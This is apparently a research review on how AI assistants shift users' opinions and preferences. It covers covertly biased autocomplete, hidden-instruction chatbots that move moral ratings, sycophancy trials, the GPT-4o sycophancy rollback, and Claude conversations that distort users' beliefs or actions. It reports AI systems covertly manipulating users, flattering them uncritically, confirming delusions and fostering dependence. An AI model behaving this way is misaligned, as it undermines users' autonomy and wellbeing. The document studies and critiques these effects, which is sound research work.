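An assistant can also influence a person while appearing to help her say what she thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to favour one side. People who used it favoured that side more in their posts than people who wrote alone, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it.

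When a writer argued strongly against the view GPT-3 had been instructed to promote, the model's suggestions agreed with her instead. To keep the assistant one-sided, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert another hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. Without their intervention, the model would have been more likely to reinforce her opinion than to change it.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026, with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and biased suggestions moved their opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect. Even the roughly 30 percent who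 accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position.

In the other experiment, researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after they finished writing. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that most people hadn't noticed a problem, and that roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

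It is unclear why the warnings failed, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. People who write with AI suggestions tend to judge and develop the suggested ideas instead of searching their memories for their own. A warning might make writers judge a suggestion more harshly, but it wouldn't supply the ideas they would have had without the suggestion.

Suspicion does seem to help people resist persuasion when an assistant argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. Williams-Ceci and others measured only the short-term influence of the writing assistants, so how long it lasts is unknown.

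### Conspiracy beliefs and welcome influence

Researchers have also used persuasive assistants to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that personalised conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In a later review, cited by Velez and colleagues, the average reduction across nine trials of such conversations was 0.45 standard deviations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked about equally well whether the researchers introduced the model as an AI or as a human expert, so the evidence it presented seems to matter more than any special trust in machines.

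A lasting effect is desirable here. If a man stops believing that NASA faked the moon landings because someone has shown him good evidence, it would be a pity if he went back to believing it a week later. Duration makes any change more important, whether good or bad. To tell which it is, we need to know whether he was persuaded or manipulated, which depends on whether the evidence was sound and whether he had a fair chance to reject it.

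The technique doesn't settle the matter, because making many specific factual claims also made the political chatbots persuasive, even when nearly a third of the claims were wrong. And someone who gives up a conspiracy theory has changed a belief about the world, but may care about honest government as much as before.

### A hidden chatbot and moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to have changed something deeper. They recruited 53 people, average age 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Each person read descriptions of eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated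 all eight acts once more.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with secret instructions to change the person's rating. If she had given more than 5, it argued for leniency, and if she had given less than 5, it argued for strictness. If she had given exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four acts, which served as controls, a chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs.

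Twenty-six of the people who returned had experienced pressure in both directions. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These shifts are more informative than the paper's standardised effect sizes, which appear to be mislabelled. Cohen's d should be the average effect divided by a standard deviation. Teng and colleagues report a d of 0.181 for the overall effect at the first test, and of 0.735 (leniency) and 1.576 (strictness) for the separate directions. Taken literally, these values mean that the overall effect is small and the directional ones are large.

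But most of the printed values match the standard deviation of the changes instead of the average change divided by that standard deviation. Recalculating from the paper's other statistics gives about 0.49 overall, 0.54 for leniency and 0.79 for strictness, so the supposed contrast mostly disappears.

The recalculation also undermines the paper's claim that the effects grew stronger over two weeks. The overall effect falls from 0.49 to 0.31, the effect of arguing for strictness falls from 0.79 to 0.65, and the effect of arguing for leniency hardly changes. The main increase was in the variation between people. The average shifts in rating points also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

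### Regression to the mean

A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where many of them would have gone anyway. Suppose a woman's ratings of the manager average 6 but vary with her mood between 4 and 8. If she says 8 today, her next rating will probably be lower, and if she says 4, it will probably be higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot would have argued for leniency after an 8 and for strictness after a 4, so it could have seemed persuasive in both cases without affecting her.

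The control acts don't solve this problem in the main analysis, because Teng and colleagues averaged their ratings together regardless of where they started. If high control ratings drift down and low ones drift up, the average stays near 5.4 and moral judgements appear stable. The overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw, because it counts any movement towards the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot but lets upward and downward movements cancel out in the controls.

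In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the control acts by whether their initial ratings were above or below 5, and compared each group with the acts the chatbot had argued about in the corresponding direction. Just after the conversations, ratings of the control acts had barely changed, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about had moved significantly more (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect). Regression to the mean therefore can't easily explain the immediate shift, as might be expected when people could still remember the ratings they had given a few minutes earlier.

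At the third test, after two weeks, the control ratings that started above 5 had fallen significantly since the second test, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it would also mean that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the first and last tests for the split controls, so we can't tell whether the persuaded ratings ended up further from where they started than the matching controls did.

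The control conversation also leaves room for doubt. Thinking for five minutes about why a manager might promote a relative may soften people's judgement without any pressure, and people who chatted about cats did not do that thinking. Velez and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced account of its benefits and harms. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is better evidence that slanted conversations can affect opinions for weeks, though the effect was modest and the opinion was about technology.

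Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it. The experiment gives fair evidence that a short conversation can change how someone rates a particular act a few minutes later, but weak evidence that the change lasts two weeks.

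### Ratings, opinions and values

Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. Values apply to many cases, but the participants rated the same eight acts each time. Someone who becomes more lenient towards the manager may care less about fairness, or she may just have thought of an excuse for him. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Across both directions, these ratings moved slightly at first, but the effect had gone after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that their chatbot had no instructions to change views on punishment, so this isn't strong evidence either way of whether values changed.

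The political experiments seem to have worked mainly by changing beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that facts persuaded people better than any other strategy they tried. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the assistant to persuade. These results suggest that someone can change her mind about a policy because she has new information, while wanting the same things as before. They don't prove that values are hard to change, because moral reframing appeals to existing values and doesn't try to replace them.

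Opinions on the death penalty are probably the closest these experiments came to values, since many people hold them as a matter of principle. But one suggestion in Williams-Ceci's experiment was that the death penalty violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and a writer could accept that as a point of law without changing her view of what murderers deserve.

A change in someone's values should also affect how they judge acts that the chatbot never discussed, but Teng and colleagues don't report testing for this. Three of their eight acts would suit such a test because they all involve favouritism: a manager promotes his relative, a judge hears a friend's case, and a player passes the ball only to his close friends. If discussing the manager with the chatbot made someone more tolerant of the judge and the player several weeks later, it would be reasonable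 to say that one of their values had changed.

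## Experiments with weeks of ordinary assistant use

An assistant told to persuade people can change their opinions, but most people who open ChatGPT want a recipe, a draft or someone to complain to. Trials of this ordinary use test whether people's preferences shift even when the assistant has no instruction to change them. Most of these trials measure whether people would rather talk about their troubles with a machine or with another person.

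### Choosing whom to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then assigned each person at random to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of the choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in a repeat. The human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

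The 944 people in the analysis rated the AI above the human listener only if they had first chosen the AI. But the conversation affected what people said they would choose next, whatever their first choice. Of those who had talked with an AI, 70.1 percent said they would pick an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked with a human.

Most of the 25-point gap seems to come from people who were assigned to a human and found a stranger less judgemental than they had feared. In that group, the share choosing AI fell from 62 percent to 45.5. Among those assigned to an AI, it rose by only 2 points, from about 68 percent. This breakdown of the gap is rough, because the wording of the question changed slightly and no group went without a conversation.

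### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The trial's main measures included emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) first described the trial.

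At the start and end of the trial, people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both AI and humans. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing humans fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison, and something else that month could have contributed to these changes. The comparison between topics is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the topics at random.

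| Assigned topic | Chose AI, start to end (percent) | Chose a human, start to end (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 to 43.2 | 82.6 to 72.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9 to 34.4 | 80.5 to 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 to 19.0 | 83.1 to 81.6 |

The non-personal group barely changed, so daily use alone did not shift the preference. After adjustment for people's first answers, the personal and open-ended groups were both significantly more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI at the end. Only the personal group was significantly less likely to choose a human. About a tenth of conversations in the open-ended group, which is closest to everyday use, involved emotional support, compared with 43 percent in the personal group. Yet the preference for AI grew almost as much in the open-ended group, so a small number of such conversations may be enough to shift it.

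The table shows that 31.6 percent of the personal group chose AI before the trial, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between random groups of this size. Dropout may explain it, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to abandon the personal topics, those who remained would have been unusually open to it. Adjusting for their first answers may not fully correct for that.

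People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. This correlation may not be causal, because people who were warming to the assistant anyway would probably confide in it more and so receive more validation.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of validation directly by randomly assigning 1,400 American adults to four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with different versions of GPT-4o in twelve sessions over three weeks. One version agreed with users, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. The fourth group had no assigned AI. The researchers picked topics on which flattery might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

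The sycophantic assistant's instructions covered how to respond to people's views but did not mention whom people should turn to for advice. The table compares its users with the neutral assistant's. The analysis covered 1,364 people across the four groups.

| Outcome | Difference from the neutral assistant (s.d.) | Detectable effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the AI's advice relative to that of close friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
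| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Both detectable effects are small. People with the sycophantic assistant still leaned towards asking friends and family for advice, but by a margin 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Satisfaction was measured weekly, but the group without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

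Ibrahim and colleagues think that people began to hold their friends to a higher standard. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction, although this kind of analysis can't prove that the gap caused the effect.

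In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. A developer who trained an assistant on such choices could therefore reduce users' satisfaction with their friends without rewarding that outcome.

### Advice after a quarrel

Flattery can also make people less willing to repair their relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people talk to an AI about a real conflict from their past. The AI either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. After eight rounds of messages, people with the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship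 was half a point lower, or about 10 percent.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. An endorsing reply reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28 percent in one experiment and 21 percent in the other. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of the letter-writers apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with three-quarters after a disapproving one.

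The experiments had no neutral assistant, so some of the difference may be because disapproval made people more contrite. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic replies had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results are compatible, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise. Cheng and colleagues add that people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, comparing sycophantic replies with neutral ones would understate the effect of flattery.

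Like the ratings of the manager who promoted his relative, this is evidence of a change in judgement about one case, not necessarily a change in values. The sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which may be enough to explain the change in judgement.

### Personalised assistants and a one-year follow-up

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Tailored to you*, 2026) tested whether an assistant influences users more when it knows about them. For five days, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and the third had no personal information.

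Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the assistant, how much they said they disclosed, or how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice. It also did not make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance or feel more regret about sharing information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant over the five days and found it more competent and useful. Repeated use seems to matter more than personalisation, but the study had no comparison group that went without AI, so the researchers can't be sure the conversations caused these changes.

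People became less comfortable asking other humans for advice after using the version with memory or the one with no personal information, but not after using the one with a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the profile made the assistant seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but they did not test this.

All three groups also became more willing to say it is acceptable for people to seek friendship or care from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. A view about what is acceptable for everyone is closer to a value than liking one product is. But the change could also come from a new belief, such as that chatbots are safer than participants had assumed.

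*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up to a 2024 experiment in which 89 people used an AI for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey. The two groups showed no detectable differences in attitudes to AI, dependence on it, problematic use, loneliness or social connectedness.

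This is reassuring about large effects, but the study had 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, so it would often miss effects smaller than about half a standard deviation. The effects in the sycophancy trial were less than half that size. Both groups had also been free to use AI as they liked for a year.

Problematic use, which people find hard to control and which interferes with their lives, was uncommon. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. However, the 35 people who did not return had been more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition (74 percent, compared with 47 percent). The follow-up may have missed some of the people most at risk.

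People who said they used AI for company or escape scored about half a point higher on problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for most of this association, and frequency of use accounted for less. But the association doesn't show that AI created these motives. People's ranking by strength of motive stayed much the same, which suggests fairly stable differences between them, though everyone's motives could have strengthened.

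### Learning about AI or caring about different things

The simplest innocent explanation for a shift towards AI is that people learn the assistant is better than they expected. Shi and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their short experiments. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. People who had originally wanted a human now rated it as highly as those who wanted an AI had at the start.

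A simple formula separates this from a change in what people care about. The appeal of an AI over a human can be written as

appeal = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − hᵢ)

where aᵢ and hᵢ are how well someone expects the AI and the human to do on quality i, such as support or freedom from judgement, and wᵢ is how much she cares about that quality. If the total is positive, she chooses the AI. Learning changes her expectations, a and h. If she comes to care about different things, the weights w change.

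Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives support a weight of 3 and freedom from judgement a weight of 2. She expects the AI to score 3 for support and 6 for freedom from judgement, and a human to score 5 and 4. The AI's weighted advantage is 3 × (3 − 5) + 2 × (6 − 4) = −2, so she chooses the human. If a good conversation raises the AI's expected support score to 4.5, its advantage becomes 2.5 and she chooses the AI. She would give the same survey answer if her expectations had not changed but the weight she gave to support had fallen to 1, because the AI's advantage would then be 2.

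Researchers could distinguish learning from a change in what people value by estimating how much weight people give to each expected benefit before and after a period of use. If the old weights and the new expectations predict people's new choices, learning is enough to explain those choices. Shi and colleagues estimated the weights for people's first choices and found that expected emotional support mattered most. But after the conversation, people rated only the partner they had been given, so the data don't allow a full comparison.

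Another test would give some people accurate information about how well AI conversations go, without letting them have any. If their choices changed as much as those of people who used the assistant, information alone could explain the change. If people are learning, the effect should also be largest among newcomers, and it should reverse if they discover that the assistant's sympathy was indiscriminate. A change in what people care about should show even when no assistant is available. For example, they might become less willing to listen to a friend's troubles.

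In the month-long trial, the share of the personal group choosing humans fell by 10 percentage points. Simple learning explains this result less well. Participants could choose both AI and humans, so discovering that AI was helpful gave them no reason to stop choosing humans. But some people may have thought the question asked for their favourite, in which case learning could explain the fall.

The most direct evidence that AI's effects on what people want are not entirely harmless comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions every weekday. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions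 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points.

Their desire for AI company did not fade with their enjoyment. At the end of the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. Sadness when conversations ended also rose over the month, and rose faster among these users. If people had only been learning how enjoyable the assistant was, their desire for more should have weakened as the enjoyment faded. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference to their intentions a month later. The relationship-seeking versions also produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

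But learning could still explain part of this. The relationship-seeking versions remained slightly more engaging than the others, and people may have learned that AI companionship in general could suit them, even as they tired of the AI they were using. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues classify 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but random variation in ratings would put some people in that category anyway. The difference between versions is a better guide. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern.

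### Paid participants and unmeasured values

The participants in these trials were mostly paid volunteers who talked to an assistant on a schedule. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that such trials attract people who are willing to be observed. Payment may also lead people to confide in a chatbot who otherwise never would, which could make the effects larger than in ordinary life. But participants used the assistant for only five or ten minutes a day, far less than the heaviest users do, so the effects on those users could be larger than the trials suggest.

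Most of the outcomes are also self-reports. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track whom people turned to for support. Someone who says she would choose an AI may still call her sister when something goes wrong. Ratings and messages from deployed assistants can show more of what people do, but without random assignment the assistant's effects are harder to identify.

The month-long trial with OpenAI and the sycophancy trial both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Kirk and colleagues used the less capable Llama-3.1-70B. Newer assistants may give better support, flatter people less, or be harder to give up. The short experiments by Shi and colleagues produced similar results with GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so at least that effect doesn't depend on a single model.

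Neither these trials nor the feed experiments report a before-and-after measure of broad values. Psychologists already have questionnaires that measure values, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for tracking shifts in users' perspectives. Adding one to a trial's first and last surveys would take little extra effort.

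## Records of deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of how people use them outside studies, when users choose their own topics and aren't paid to take part. These records cover far more people than any trial, so they can reveal behaviour too rare to show up among a thousand volunteers. But they include no comparison group of people who didn't use the assistant, and they don't show what users do after they close the window.

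### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI says the model also fuelled users' anger and reinforced their negative emotions.

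The update combined the reward signal from users' ratings with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards agreement, but it had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode therefore can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in that signal to find out.

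Several kinds of test missed the problem. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users. OpenAI judged the trial with ordinary users partly by their ratings, but it had just trained the model partly on such ratings, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was sound.

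By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalise advice that people come to regret, but not a lasting change of preference like Alice's.

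The sudden release and withdrawal of the flattering version was close to an experiment. OpenAI could have checked whether people who had used it for a few days rated honest replies lower afterwards. It does not report such a comparison in either of its accounts of the episode.

### Distortion in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

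Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her belief about reality. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, which would distort her value judgement. Or she could ask it to draft a public comment because she is short of time, and send one that doesn't reflect her position, which would distort her action.

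To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each kind of distortion from none to severe. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its research summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe | Moderate | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | The assistant confirms a delusion |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
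| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

These rates measure potential distortion, not confirmed harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to visiting a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about his health, so she could easily override his wishes, but she may act entirely in his interest. Similarly, someone who asks Claude whether her partner is treating her badly may get an answer she would agree with after long reflection.

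The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as expressions of regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then felt that the words were not their own. The researchers detected no distorted value judgements in the December sample. But a person whose values an assistant had changed would have little reason to complain, especially not in the same conversation, so the absence of such cases is only weak reassurance.

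The rates are also rough because some of the AI ratings may be wrong. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated as severe would still be within one level. Even a low error rate matters when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 5,000 as severe for value judgements, those mistakes would make up about 40 percent of the severe cases in that row.

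The risk also depends heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Software came up in about 40 percent of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate, so an assistant that people use mainly for company could have a much higher one. Users had usually asked for the verdict or the script, and they rarely objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy would help but would not be enough, because people often hand over their judgement willingly.

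### What users and a preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was below average when there were signs that a value judgement or an action had been distorted, since those signs often included regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average. Users can therefore mark down a conversation when they notice that it harmed them, but they may rate it highly if they don't notice.

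One would expect this pattern if real ratings contain the incentive that Williams and colleagues built into their simulations. It doesn't prove that users preferred the riskier replies, because they didn't see safer ones for comparison. People discussing a painful break-up may also be more grateful for any reply than people whose code won't run, although Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns within each subject area.

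Instead of training on raw ratings, developers can use a preference model, which scores replies during RLHF, and train it to favour replies that are honest and harmless as well as helpful. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of this kind on 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of them. The share of selected replies that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the sets grew. It would have fallen if the preference model had reliably given such replies lower scores.

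Users apparently liked risky conversations. The preference model did not favour them, but it exerted little pressure against them either. The test was limited because the researchers had picked prompts that were likely to produce bad replies, and because the AI grader was inconsistent. The grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one reply added that the user knew best.

### Why the rate rose

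The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It rose most sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. However, the rise took several months, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Users also raised risky topics more often, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate went up within those topics too.

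Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models alone could also produce a rise. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about basic errors and 5 risky conversations. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20, the share of risky conversations rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent, though there are still only 5 of them. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes increasing flattery a less likely explanation.

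### Whether ChatGPT users' ideas became less diverse

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected a feedback loop in which models learn from people's messages, repeat the most popular ideas back to them, and then learn from the narrower messages that result. In their mathematical model, such a loop can entrench false beliefs. To look for early signs of the loop across a whole population of users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year.

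A language model first extracted some 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. Qiu and colleagues arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. Their main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Their measure of diversity can be written as

D = 1 − log(average of N / n(u, v)) / log N

Here N is the number of concepts in the tree, and n(u, v) is the number in the smallest branch that contains both u and v. The average is over random pairs of concepts from people's messages. D is 1 if every pair is unrelated, because the smallest shared branch is then the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair contains 1,000.

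The measure is very sensitive to repetition. In the same tree, D would also be about 0.5 if one pair in a thousand were identical and all the others were completely unrelated. Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 conversations that began with the same text as many others, but a few people who kept sending similar requests could still have lowered D.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend changed direction when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches they could test. At one of these, the switch to a later version of GPT-3.5, four of their five alternative measures showed no significant downturn. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users, the new versions again seemed to reduce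 diversity, but the result on the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The mix of users and tasks may also have changed. People might have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, which would change the diversity of each model's conversations without changing anyone's ideas. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts, but they say they could not rule out every such cause. Even if the new versions did narrow what people typed, this would not establish the feedback loop, because a new version could have that effect by answering differently, whether or not it had learned from earlier users.

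The measure also tracks topics rather than opinions. Someone who asks for arguments for the death penalty and someone who asks for arguments against it have both mentioned the death penalty. A population could therefore become less diverse by this measure while disagreeing as much as ever.

### Words that spread into speech

The evidence that assistants change people's style is better. Written text is hard to interpret, because a word that ChatGPT favours may appear in an email only because the sender pasted in ChatGPT's text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes, in data that now run to April 2026. It compares each word that ChatGPT favours with a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's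 release.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts 44 percent more often than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found increases in unscripted speech, but they were smaller than in writing and not significant for "delve". It notes that ChatGPT may have amplified words that were already spreading.

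To support their case, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern.

People can evidently pick up an assistant's habits without knowing it, but using a word such as "mug" doesn't commit anyone to a moral view. Such habits can also reverse, as happened with "delve". By the end of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15 percent below the comparison. Newer models had stopped using the word so often, and many people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, though a value picked up from an assistant might be harder to recognise.

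### Similar petitions and a withdrawn result

Most records of deployed assistants lack a comparison group, but those from the petition site Change.org have one. The site gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The tool made the typical petition 49 percent longer and increased the average similarity between petitions by 23 percent. The petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

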